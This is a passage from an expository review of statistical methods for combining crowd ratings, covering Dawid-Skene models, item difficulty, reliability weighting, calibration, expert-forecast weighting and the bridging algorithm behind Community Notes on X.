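Burrell and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, checked some of these assumptions on seven collections of yes-or-no labels with known answers. They first tested whether each worker was equally accurate on items whose answer was yes and items whose answer was no, as the three-rater formula assumes. They measured the gap between each worker's two accuracies, then shuffled the correct answers among the items to see how large a gap chance would produce.

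In all seven collections, the real gap was larger than chance could plausibly explain. The median gap ranged from 6.5 percentage points for sentences from film reviews to 40.8 points for photographs of birds. This strongly supports using confusion matrices rather than a single accuracy figure. A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) suggests how much the difference can matter. When simulated raters missed positive items more often than they raised false alarms, the Dawid–Skene model recovered 88.1% of the labels from three ratings per item, compared with 79.4% for a rule that gave each rater a single weight.

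But the Dawid–Skene model also assumes that all items of the same class are equally difficult. Burrell and Schoenebeck found that it fitted best in three of seven collections, including Snow and colleagues' labels for textual entailment and the order of events. A model that also allowed items to differ in difficulty fitted the other four better.

Han and colleagues found a similar problem with the dental X-rays. They used each fitted model to generate artificial ratings and compared these with the real ones. The Dawid–Skene model failed because it didn't reproduce how the dentists' positive votes were spread across the X-rays. Every model that passed included item difficulty.

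Differences in difficulty violate the independence assumption, because several dentists will miss the same hard-to-see decay. A model that doesn't account for this gives too much weight to their agreement.

### Item difficulty

The best-known extension of the Dawid–Skene model to cover difficulty is GLAD, short for "generative model of labels, abilities, and difficulties". *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula for the probability that a rater labels an item correctly:

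probability correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

Here α is the rater's ability and β is the item's easiness. On an item with β = 1, a rater with α = 2 is right 88% of the time and a rater with α = 0.5 is right 62% of the time. On a harder item with β = 0.25, the figures fall to 62% and 53%. A mistake on a hard item therefore counts less against a rater than a mistake on an easy one.

As long as β is positive, a rater with any ability does better than chance on even the hardest item. This assumption fits a blurry photograph, but not a misleading question such as the one about Pennsylvania's capital. Han and colleagues subtract difficulty from ability instead, so their model can represent items on which most raters do worse than chance. But the votes on a misleading item can look the same as the votes on an easy item with the opposite answer. Unless there is other evidence that the item is misleading,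 a model built on the assumption that raters are competent will classify it as easy and accept the majority's answer.

An item's difficulty is also harder to estimate than a rater's reliability. *Recovering Top-Two Answers and Confusion Probability in Multi-Choice Crowdsourcing* (2023) found that estimating difficulty required more data, both in theory and in simulations. This is probably partly because a rater may label hundreds of items, while each item usually gets only a few labels.

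### Scores and comparisons

For numerical ratings, the natural measure of reliability is the variance of a rater's errors. If errors are independent and centred on the truth, the most accurate weighted average gives each rater a weight inversely proportional to that variance. A rater whose errors have variance 1 gets four times the weight of one whose errors have variance 4.

In *Decoding Information from noisy, redundant, and intentionally-distorted sources*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues estimate these variances without an answer key. They start with the plain average of each item's ratings and measure each rater's average squared distance from it. Then they calculate a weighted average, measure the distances again, and repeat until the results settle. One problem is that giving a rater more weight moves the average towards that rater's scores, which makes the rater look even more accurate.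 Yu and colleagues begin with less extreme weights, based on the standard deviation, partly because these are numerically more stable.

In one simulation, they gave every rater a separate bias of up to 5 points in either direction on each item, with true quality ranging from 0 to 10. The estimates were only slightly less accurate than without the biases. But they drew each bias separately, so the biases could cancel out. They acknowledge in a footnote that if all the ratings are biased in the same direction, no method can recover the true quality from the ratings alone.

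Raters often find it easier to say which of two items is better than to give each a score. The usual model for such data is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a quality score q and sets the probability that item i beats item j at

e^(qᵢ) / (e^(qᵢ) + e^(qⱼ))

Crowd-BT, proposed by Chen, Bennett and colleagues in 2013, gives each rater a reliability η, the probability that the rater reports the preference drawn from the Bradley–Terry model rather than its reverse. If one item's score is 1 point higher than another's, the Bradley–Terry probability that it wins is 73%. A rater with η = 0.9 will choose it with probability 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27, or about 68%. If η is 0.5, the rater will choose it half the time, however large the difference in quality.

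*Ranking a Set of Objects using Heterogeneous Workers* (2023) instead multiplies the difference in quality by the rater's reliability. Under this model, weak raters go wrong mainly on close comparisons, while Crowd-BT's weak raters can reverse an obvious comparison as easily as a close one. This model therefore suits raters with poor judgment, and Crowd-BT suits raters who aren't paying attention. Both approaches estimate quality and reliability together, so errors that raters share can distort the estimates, as in the models for labels.

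### Learning from the items themselves

The models so far use only the ratings, not the content of the posts or photographs. In 2010, Raykar and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that predicts an item's class from its content, while also estimating the raters' reliability. Rodrigues and Pereira (2017), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, did the same with a neural network. In the expectation step, the classifier's prediction for each item replaces the overall frequency of the class. The maximization step then updates the confusion matrices as before and retrains the classifier on the new class probabilities.

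The classifier works much like an additional rater who has seen every item. This helps most when each item has only one or two labels, because the classifier can use the labels other people gave to similar items.

Rodrigues and Pereira also propose a simpler method, the crowd layer, which doesn't use EM. They add a final layer to the network that converts its prediction of the true class into a prediction of each rater's label, using a separate matrix for each rater. Ordinary neural network training adjusts the classifier and the matrices together. If a rater often labels cats as dogs, that rater's matrix can account for the mistake, so the classifier doesn't have to learn it. After training, they remove the extra layer and keep the classifier.

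They warn that if the layer is too flexible, the classifier's output can stop being a meaningful estimate of the truth, because the rater matrices can compensate for almost anything it produces. They found it best to start each matrix as if the rater made no mistakes. Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023) later proved in *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels* that, under certain conditions, such methods can recover both the raters' error patterns and the correct classifier, even when each rater labels only some of the items.

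A classifier can also make a shared error worse. If most raters prefer long answers, the classifier can easily learn to favor length. Its predictions will then match the judgments of raters who judge by length, and their estimated reliability will rise.

A further extension lets reliability vary from item to item. A nurse might label medical questions very well and legal ones badly, and a single score would make the nurse look mediocre at both. *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues, 2019) trains a second neural network to predict whether a particular rater will be right about a particular item. The paper reports that this network estimates reliability accurately and improves the final labels. Because the model has so many parameters, it is first trained on labels from a simpler method, such as majority vote,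 and its starting estimates therefore include that method's mistakes.

### Similarity to other judges

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, tested a much simpler method. They calculated how often each judge agreed with each of the others, averaged the percentages, and treated the judges with the highest averages as the most accurate. If errors are independent, the expected difference in average agreement between judges j and i is

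(pⱼ − pᵢ) × (N − 2) / (N − 1) × (2p̄ − 1)

where N is the number of judges and p̄ is the average accuracy of the other judges. With ten judges and p̄ at 70%, someone who is right 90% of the time will agree with the others about 11 percentage points more than someone who is right 60% of the time. The difference disappears if p̄ is 50% and reverses if it is lower.

They tested the method on four collections of yes-or-no decisions, checking accuracy against medical follow-up, later events or known facts rather than the crowd's own opinion.

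| Judges | Cases | Rank correlation between similarity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 101 radiologists | 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| 40 dermatologists | 108 skin lesions | 0.83 |
| 90 forecasters | 94 geopolitical events | 0.84 |
| 99 people | 1,000 questions about which of two cities is larger | 0.84 |

These are strong results for a method that needs no answer key. It still worked when Kurvers and colleagues chose judges on one set of cases and tested them on another, and 20 to 30 decisions per judge were enough. Groups of three judges with high similarity also made better majority decisions than groups with low similarity. But two of the four collections come from medical specialists, so they are weaker evidence about lay raters.

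The lower figure for mammograms may partly reflect how the researchers measured accuracy. Only 27 of the 155 women had cancer, and the measure gave equal weight to accuracy on women with and without it. A radiologist who almost never suspected cancer could agree with colleagues on most cases and still score badly on accuracy. Kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, might work better here, and Kurvers and colleagues suggest it for future work.

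The method worked because good judges made similar decisions, while poor judges made different mistakes. In simulations it also worked, though less well, when judges' decisions were correlated. But Kurvers and colleagues note that it can fail if decisions are more strongly correlated within some groups of judges than others. In the earlier example of three raters, each rater's average agreement with the other two is 62%, 60% and 56% when errors are independent, which ranks them correctly. The error shared by raters 2 and 3 changes these figures to 62%, 66% and 62%, putting rater 2 first. Where raters differ in politics, a rater's high similarity to others may simply reflect membership of the larger camp, so some platforms model viewpoint separately.

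Kurvers and colleagues found that similarity predicted accuracy only on cases that the majority got right. Their method selects people who are good overall, but it doesn't find the few who know better when most people are mistaken.

Selecting judges is most useful when they differ a lot in accuracy. In the seven collections that Burrell and Schoenebeck studied, workers clearly differed, but most of the best were only slightly more accurate than a typical worker. Only the bird photographs had a distinct group of experts.

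## Whether weighting raters improves on counting them equally

The fourth premise is that a verdict improves when better raters count for more. If we know how reliable each rater is, and the raters' errors are independent, no way of combining the votes does better on average than weighting them by reliability. Usually we can only estimate reliability, and then it is hard to do much better than equal weighting.

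### The best weights when reliabilities are known

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes, and a rater is right with probability p. If the rater says yes, the odds that yes is correct are p to 1 − p. When errors are independent, we can combine the evidence by multiplying the odds from all the yes votes and dividing by the odds from all the no votes. Adding and subtracting logarithms gives the same result, so each vote should have the weight

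ln(p / (1 − p))

and the verdict should be the answer with the larger total. Someone who guesses gets a weight of zero. Someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, which turns their votes around. According to *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026), the rule goes back to Nitzan and Paroush in 1982, and the Dawid–Skene model applies the same formula to reliabilities estimated without an answer key.

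A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. If the 90% rater says yes and two 60% raters say no, the odds are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, in favor of yes. The weighted vote therefore always follows the 90% rater and is right 90% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a majority vote.

In this case the weighted vote gains nothing from the weaker raters. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that weighting beats the best rater alone if the other raters' weights add up to more than the best rater's. With two options, it takes six raters who are each right 60% of the time to outweigh one who is right 90% of the time. Agreement among weak raters is stronger evidence when there are more options, because raters who are wrong are less likely to choose the same answer. With K options, and mistakes spread evenly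 over the wrong ones, a rater who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln((K − 1)p / (1 − p)). With four options, three raters at 60% who agree outweigh one at 90%.

Ai and colleagues also simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions with four raters who were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. A majority vote with random tie-breaking was right 85.1% of the time, the best rater 90.3% and the optimally weighted vote 91.4%. Most of the improvement came from keeping weak raters from outvoting the best one. Equal weights are optimal if all the raters are equally reliable.

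### What estimation costs

If we test a rater who is right 80% of the time on 20 items with known answers, the measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 percentage points. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2016) proves that estimates made without an answer key can approach this precision when there are enough raters and items. But an error of 9 points changes the rater's weight a lot. The correct weight is 1.4, while an estimate one standard error too low gives 0.9 and an estimate one standard error too high gives 2.1. A rater who is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of a perfect score on 20 items, and the formula gives a perfect score infinite weight.

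Errors in the weights do more harm when the raters are similarly accurate. Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time, so that a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If we weight them by their scores on 20 test items each, one rater will outweigh the other two combined nearly half the time by luck, and the weighted vote will be right only about 74% of the time. If instead one rater is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the same test works well, and the weighted vote is right about 89% of the time.

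Measured differences between raters also exaggerate the real ones. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, analysed most of Snow and colleagues' textual entailment labels. The 164 workers' accuracies had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, but each worker had labelled only 34 of these items on average, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of at least 6 points.

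A common remedy is to give every rater imaginary earlier labels. Pullin and colleagues' Bayesian version of the Dawid–Skene model in effect does this. *Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) does the same, then weights each rater by one divided by their error rate, measured against the current estimate of the truth. Suppose each rater starts with 15 imaginary labels, three of them wrong. A newcomer's weight is 15/3, or 5. It rises to 20/3, or 6.7, after five correct labels, and to 215/3, or about 72, after 200. On real data, the method's accuracy rose steeply as the number of imaginary labels increased towards ten, because the added labels steadied the weights of people who had labelled very few items.

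### A few experts, or many specialists

Gao and Zhou describe one crowd in which weighting does much better than counting raters equally and another in which it does worse. They use a simplified Dawid–Skene model in which each rater has a single accuracy and labels every item.

In the first crowd, a few experts are always right and everyone else guesses at random. The guessers' votes mostly cancel, but the remaining imbalance can outweigh the experts' votes. With ten experts among 100 raters, the majority is wrong about 15% of the time, and with three experts about 38%. Gao and Zhou prove that as such a crowd grows, majority voting becomes reliable only if the number of experts grows faster than the square root of the crowd's size. The Dawid–Skene model identifies the experts, and its error rate falls exponentially as their number grows, but the proof of this requires more than 100,000 items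 for 100 raters.

In the second crowd, suggested by Nihar Shah, everyone is a specialist. Imagine 100 raters and 10,000 posts, 9,900 about medicine and 100 about law. Half the raters specialize in medicine and half in law, and each is right 80% of the time in their own subject and guesses in the other. Since nearly all the posts are medical, the model estimates that the medical specialists are right about 80% of the time and the law specialists about 50%. It therefore gives almost no weight to the law specialists, even on legal posts, and gets about half of those posts wrong. A majority vote gets more than 99.9% of both kinds right, because the specialists' majority for the right answer is almost always larger than any majority the guessers form for the wrong one.

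The weighted vote still gets 99.5% of all the posts right, so a platform that checked only overall accuracy could easily miss that its weights had made the verdicts on a rare kind of content no better than guesses. The platform could estimate raters' reliability separately for each subject, but only if it knew which posts belonged to which subject and had enough labels for each.

### Benchmarks on real labels

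Real crowds fall between these two. Li and colleagues took their code for existing methods from an earlier comparison of 17 aggregation methods on five collections. In four of the collections, raters chose between fixed options. The table gives the percentage of items that each method labelled correctly.

| Task | Ratings per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Range of all methods except majority vote |
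|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two listings describe the same product? | 3 | 89.7 | 93.7 | 64.6 to 93.8 |
| Is a tweet positive about a company? | 20 | 93.3 | 96.0 | 93.8 to 96.0 |
| How relevant is a document to a topic? | 4.9 | 54.2 | 61.3 | 45.3 to 61.6 |
| What age rating should a website have? | 8.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 35.3 to 36.5 |

The Dawid–Skene model matched majority voting or beat it by up to 7 points in every comparison. It did well on product listings because workers easily recognised different products but often missed that two listings described the same one, and a confusion matrix can represent this difference in error rates. Some other methods did much worse than majority voting, and none improved on it for the age ratings.

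For the fifth collection, which contained numerical ratings of emotion, the plain average beat all three weighted methods that could handle numbers. Its typical error was 17.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 19.0 to 25.9 for the weighted methods. Snow and colleagues had also gained very little by correcting their emotion ratings, even with expert labels.

Li and colleagues then tested majority voting, nine existing methods and their own on 19 collections, some of which the earlier comparison had also used. They write in their abstract that most methods do worse than majority voting when items have five or more labels from mostly competent workers. Their results table doesn't support this. Majority voting averaged 82.0% correct, and seven of the nine existing methods averaged between 1 and 1.6 percentage points higher, so they made roughly 5 to 9% fewer mistakes.

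However, these gains were inconsistent. Of the nine methods tested, only GLAD, which also models item difficulty, was significantly better than majority voting at the 5% level, and one such result in nine could be due to chance. The new method gained about 1.5 points and had the strongest statistical result, but Li and colleagues had chosen one of its settings based on its accuracy on the same 19 collections. Methods with confusion matrices did best where workers' accuracy varied a lot between classes, as with facial expressions and photographs of birds. They did less well where some classes were rare or there were too few labels to estimate the matrices.

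In the study by Wullschleger and colleagues, models that included item difficulty did best on four of six collections, but the margins over the next-best method were small. Poor estimates of reliability don't seem to be the main reason, because on five of the six collections the models estimated workers' abilities almost as well without the correct answers as with them. In some cases there was little left to gain. With 51 labels for each photograph in one collection, a majority vote was already right 99.2% of the time. Weighting helped more with photographs of animals that look alike, where each of 20 laypeople had provided about 2,600 labels and the mistakes followed a pattern that confusion matrices could capture.

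The results for AI raters are similar. Ai and colleagues combined the answers of four language models, including GPT-4o, and estimated each model's reliability without an answer key. Compared with majority voting, weighting raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.7% in predicting which of two AI answers GPT-4 had rated higher, from 89.3% to 90.4% on exam questions, and from 85.2% to 85.8% in predicting who would drop out of a maternal health programme. The best single model scored 91.0% on the exam questions, but nobody could have identified it for certain without some correct answers. Across all 16 combinations of stronger and weaker models, the gains from weighting ranged from 0.5 to 14.2 points. On exam questions where at least two of the four strong models had chosen the same wrong answer, weighting raised accuracy from 17% to 25%.

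Finer rating scales may leave more room for improvement, although the best evidence concerns opinions, which have no correct answer. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked 39 crowd workers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes. They used some workers' answers to predict how the others' answers would be distributed. With yes-or-no answers, a trained model hardly improved on a simple method based on averaging. With five-point answers it needed about 44% fewer people for the same accuracy, and with eleven-point answers about 54% fewer. The simple method predicts how many people will answer 3 or less using only whether each worker's answer was above 3, while the trained model can also use how far above or below. The trained model learned from past distributions of answers and didn't weight workers by reliability, so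 the result doesn't contradict the failure of reliability weighting on the emotion ratings.

### Whether to trust the stated confidence

Aggregation methods can also give a confidence level for each verdict, which matters if only the doubtful items go to an expert. A method is well calibrated if, for example, the verdicts it gives 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, tested calibration on 39 collections of human labels. For majority voting, they used the share of votes for an answer as the confidence level. Majority voting was underconfident, while the Dawid–Skene model and GLAD were overconfident.

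Vote shares understate how likely the majority is to be right. If a thousand independent raters are each right 70% of the time, about 70% of them will vote for the correct answer on every item, so the majority is almost certain to be right even though its vote share is only about 70%. Singer and colleagues prove that in a very large crowd, vote shares are calibrated only if the raters are almost always right.

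The models are probably overconfident because they assume that raters' errors are independent. Suppose ten raters who are each right 70% of the time split seven to three. Multiplying the odds gives 97% confidence in the majority's answer. If shared errors make the ten raters only as informative as five independent ones, the confidence should be roughly 84%.

Across the 39 collections, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12.0 percentage points for majority voting and 13.6 for the Dawid–Skene model. On the six collections with at least 1,000 items and ten labels per item, the gap was 12.3 points for majority voting and 5.4 for the model. More data therefore seems to make the model's confidence more trustworthy, but not majority voting's.

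Singer and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which raises all of a method's probabilities to the same power and rescales them to add up to 1. This changes the stated confidence without changing any verdict. They chose the power using items with known answers. Scaling cut the Dawid–Skene model's gap from 13.6 to 5.9 points, but majority voting's gap only from 12.0 to 10.6. Averaging the two methods' probabilities before scaling them reduced majority voting's gap to 8.5 points.

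The AI raters were eleven fairly small language models, tested on only two collections. On textual entailment, majority voting's gap was about 2 points for the AI raters and about 17 for human raters, while the Dawid–Skene model's gap was about 9 points for the AI raters and 7 for the humans. One possible reason is that AI models share more errors, as Kohli's nine models did, so their agreement is weaker evidence and a cautious vote share is closer to the truth. But on 265 questions about clinical knowledge, the gaps were 9 points for majority voting and 17 for the Dawid–Skene model, so neither method's confidence was safe to use without adjustment.

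### Performance weights in expert forecasting

Risk analysts have a similar dispute about how to combine experts. When there is little data on, say, how likely a dam is to fail, they ask several specialists and must decide whose estimates should count for more. The best-known answer is the classical model, which Roger Cooke proposed in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Each expert answers perhaps ten "seed" questions whose answers the analysts know but the expert doesn't. For each, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. One score measures how well the true values fit the expert's stated probabilities, and another rewards narrow ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the first is too low.

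Early tests of the method used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result. Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that this favors performance weights. When he left out one question at a time and tested the weights on it, they beat equal weights in only nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke replied that this test is biased against performance weights, because leaving out a question that an expert answered well lowers the weight that expert gets on that question.

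In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when scored on the questions used to set them, and in 26 when scored on the held-out questions. This is good evidence that performance weights work, even though Cooke invented the method. But their advantage came from narrower ranges, and on the held-out questions those ranges matched the true values less well than the ranges from equal weights. Someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence could still reasonably prefer equal weights.

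Ten questions may be enough for Cooke's method because experts' scores for how well their ranges fit the truth often differ by orders of magnitude. Where forecasters are more alike, equal weights do better. Plain averages of economic forecasts beat averages weighted by past performance so often that economists speak of a "forecast combination puzzle". Smith and Wallis (2009) attribute the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights, which also make weighting fail for three equally good raters.

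### When weighting pays

Two papers give different advice on combining AI raters, but both can be right because they apply to different crowds. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) recommends majority voting, citing earlier studies in which it beat the Dawid–Skene model and GLAD with 10 to 20 fairly good raters. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends those two models when kappa between the AI raters is below 0.4, or when one rater seems to have a bias the others don't share. Low agreement alone is a poor guide, because it may mean that some raters are bad, in which case weighting helps, or that all of them find the items hard, in which case there may be no better raters to favor.

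A more direct guide is the share of the measured differences between raters that is real:

variance of true accuracies / (variance of true accuracies + squared standard error)

Suppose raters' true accuracies average 80% with a standard deviation of 6 points. If each rater has labelled 20 items, real differences in accuracy account for 36 / (36 + 80), or 31%, of the variance in their observed accuracies, and the rest is luck. With 200 items each, the share is 36 / (36 + 8), or 82%. Weighting therefore suits a stable group of raters who each label many items better than a crowd of people who each label a handful and leave.

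Weighting also helps more when each item gets only a few ratings, just as choosing better raters helped Allen and colleagues' small crowds much more than their large ones. The main exception is a large crowd in which people who guess heavily outnumber people who know the answer. Weighting helps such a crowd only if the experts are good at the same kind of item throughout and the other raters' mistakes don't agree so often that the model identifies those raters as the experts.

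A platform that already has the ratings can easily find out how much weighting could matter by computing the weighted and unweighted verdicts for every item. If the two differ on 2% of the items, weighting can't raise or lower accuracy by more than 2 percentage points, and the platform only needs to check those items to see which method is more accurate.

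## Reliability and conformity when raters differ in taste or politics

People sometimes disagree about quality because they value different things. A diner who wants large portions and one who wants subtle cooking can rate the same restaurant differently without either being wrong. Nguyen, Halpern and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Modeling for Crowdsourcing Partially-Subjective Ratings*, give the example of liberals and conservatives who label political material differently, with neither group more correct. The weighting methods described so far don't account for this, because they assume that each item has one true quality and that raters who disagree about it are making mistakes.

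### How a minority can look like noise

Suppose ten people rate each of many restaurants as good or not. Seven judge only by portions and three only by cooking. Half the restaurants pass each test, and the two tests are unrelated. The three therefore agree with the seven on half of the restaurants, as they would if they tossed coins. Starting from vote shares, the Dawid–Skene model would estimate that the seven are always right and the three are guessing, and would give the three a weight of zero.

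Yet the three agree with one another about every restaurant, which people tossing coins would not do. The model can't represent this, because it assumes that only the true class makes raters agree. Equal weighting also lets the seven outvote the three, but real people are inconsistent, so the seven will sometimes split and the three will decide the result. The three can't affect the result if their weight is zero.

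Nguyen and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They worked with 24,132 ratings of how smoothly smartphones ran various apps. People tend to agree about very good and very bad items and to differ about middling ones, so their model uses an item's features to estimate how much its ratings should vary. Disagreeing with other raters then counts less against a rater on items where opinions normally differ. This protects someone who dissents on a debatable item, but not a minority that disagrees about items the majority finds clear.

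### How Community Notes separates viewpoint from helpfulness

Community Notes, which started in 2021 as Birdwatch, uses a model that allows for lasting disagreement among raters. Users of X write short notes that add context to posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) describes how the company originally displayed notes by majority rule, then switched in March 2022 to a "bridging" algorithm that favors agreement between people with different points of view.

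Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, set out the core of the algorithm, which splits each rating into four parts:

rating = general level + rater's tendency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The general level is the same for every rating. A rater's tendency is positive for generous raters and negative for harsh ones. Viewpoints can be positive or negative, so the product of the rater's and the note's viewpoints is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

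X infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings instead of asking about their politics. Its algorithm finds the values for viewpoint and helpfulness that best reproduce all the ratings, so people who rate notes alike get similar viewpoint values. A penalty on large values keeps people who have rated few notes close to neutral. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that the penalty on a note's helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoints. The model therefore tends to attribute ratings to viewpoint when either could explain them.

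X displays a note if its estimated helpfulness is at least 0.4 and it passes further checks, such as a limit on how one-sided it can be. In the invented example below, 80 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 have a viewpoint of +1. The general level is 0.2, no rater is especially generous or harsh, and there are no penalties.

| Note | Helpful, according to the 80 | Helpful, according to the 20 | Helpful, according to all 100 | Predicted rating at a neutral viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
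|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Only note B passes, although more people like note A. A viewpoint of −0.5 explains the whole difference between the two groups' ratings of A, adding 0.5 for one group and subtracting 0.5 for the other. A neutral person would therefore rate A at 0.5, and subtracting the general level of 0.2 leaves a helpfulness of 0.3. The two groups agree about B, so its viewpoint is zero and its helpfulness is 0.7 − 0.2, or 0.5.

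Bridging gives the two groups equal weight, whatever their size. The neutral rating here is the average of the two groups' averages, so each of the 20 people in the smaller group has four times as much influence as each of the 80 in the larger one.

The algorithm also measures approval across viewpoints, not truth. X may withhold an accurate note when one side is mistaken about a fact, because the model treats that side's mistake as a viewpoint, and a false note can pass if both sides share a misconception.

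### Accuracy and coverage

Direct evidence on whether displayed notes are accurate is much scarcer than evidence on how they affect the spread of posts. Some indirect evidence is encouraging. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study in which the odds of a "helpful" rating were 2.33 times higher for notes that linked to an external source, and lower for notes that linked to highly biased sources. But raters on X choose which notes to rate, unlike the politically balanced crowds that Allen and colleagues tested on news articles. The most active 10% of raters on X supply 61.5% of the ratings.

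*Fact-check?* (2026) reports that a note confirming a post's accuracy can't get the "helpful" status it needs for display, so readers see only notes marking a post as misleading. A post without a note may have been checked and found accurate, or it may not have been checked at all.

Most misleading posts probably never get a displayed note. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that only 6.9% of posts flagged by note writers received a note that raters judged helpful. The rate was about 1 in 9 for claims that are easy to check, but 1 in 22 for the most dangerous claims. Claims that are harder to check were still less likely to get a helpful note after the researchers allowed for how much attention the posts received.

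Andreou and Sirivianos counted notes rather than posts, and found that X had published 10.85% of the 2.33 million notes with enough ratings to analyse in June 2026. The rate was 27.2% for notes about scams and fraud, 9.0% for Covid and vaccines, 7.4% for elections and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. Low rates on divisive subjects are partly intended, because the system withholds notes that only one side likes, but they also mean that it does least where political disputes are sharpest. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study of 13 countries that found too little moderation of polarising posts around elections.

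One viewpoint number per person may also be too few. When Andreou and Sirivianos added a second, the model's error on ratings not used to fit it fell by 6%, and a third reduced it by only another 0.3%. They interpret the first number as left–right politics and the second, more tentatively, as trust in institutions such as health agencies. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also hardly divided them on the second number, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most on it. Adding the second number to the algorithm would not by itself get the rest of this last group published, because their estimated helpfulness was low in both versions of the model.

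Small language communities have a simpler problem, which is too few ratings. X published 7.76% of the notes written in Greek script, which had a median of 19 ratings each, compared with 37 for all notes. After adjustment for the number of ratings, the Greek rate was 11.68%, slightly above the overall rate. More Greek-speaking raters would therefore probably help more than a lower threshold. X has also used AI to try to increase the supply of notes, but according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), human raters still decide which notes X displays.

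### Delay and professional fact-checkers

Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research that found about 50% fewer reposts when a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer when it appeared after about 48 hours. By the time raters from both sides have rated a note, the false post has often finished spreading. Even then, the verdict may change. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) cites *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) as evidence that a surge of ratings can make scores unstable.

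*Community Notes* (2025) measured how much notes depend on professional fact-checkers by comparing the links in notes with the websites of 185 fact-checking organisations. Andreou and Sirivianos summarise the result as limited reliance. Counting links probably understates the dependence, because a note may cite a news report that relies on a fact-check.

*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that fact-checking articles go through several rounds of editing and may address a broader claim, while a community note usually rebuts one post. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) supports David Rand's view that notes should complement professional fact-checking, partly because volunteers are untrained and unpaid.

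### Rewarding agreement with the outcome

In September 2022 the company began giving each rater a score that rises when their ratings match a note's final status and falls when they don't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. The score measures raters against a verdict they helped produce, and it gives them a reason to predict the verdict instead of saying what they think.

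Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings from before and after 1 October 2022. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved closer to the centre. People who had been rating before October moved further towards the majority than people who joined later. Raters on the minority side also gave a smaller share of their ratings to controversial notes, a drop of 7.5 percentage points relative to the change among other raters.

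This pattern fits conformity, but other changes happened at about the same time. According to *Fact-check?*, the company revised its rating form on 3 October 2022, two days after the dividing date. Alimohammadi and colleagues note that the company had also relaxed its definition of helpfulness around then.

Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and their closeness to the note's viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Minority raters may have been hiding their opinions or, more favourably, people may have begun to judge notes less by their politics, as the system is supposed to encourage. Ratings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. A platform could test them by randomly choosing some raters whose scores don't depend on the outcome.

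Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by their consistency instead. After fitting the four parts, they measure the unexplained variation in each person's ratings and give more weight to people with less of it. Someone who consistently disagrees with the majority keeps their influence, because the viewpoint term accounts for the disagreement. The method reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7%.

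Goyal and colleagues object that giving more weight to raters with less unexplained variation favors the wrong people. Someone who always votes with their political side is predictable, so their ratings have almost no unexplained variation, even if they never consider whether a note is any good. In data from 2024, weights of this type were much higher for raters with more extreme viewpoints.

The disagreement depends on whether all raters respond equally to a note's helpfulness. Alimohammadi and colleagues use a model in which they do, so in that model a steadier rater is always more informative. But if some people don't respond to helpfulness at all, their ratings carry no information about it, however steady they are.

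### Weighting by sensitivity to quality

Goyal and colleagues therefore add one number for each rater, a sensitivity to quality:

rating = general level + rater's tendency + (sensitivity × note's helpfulness) + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

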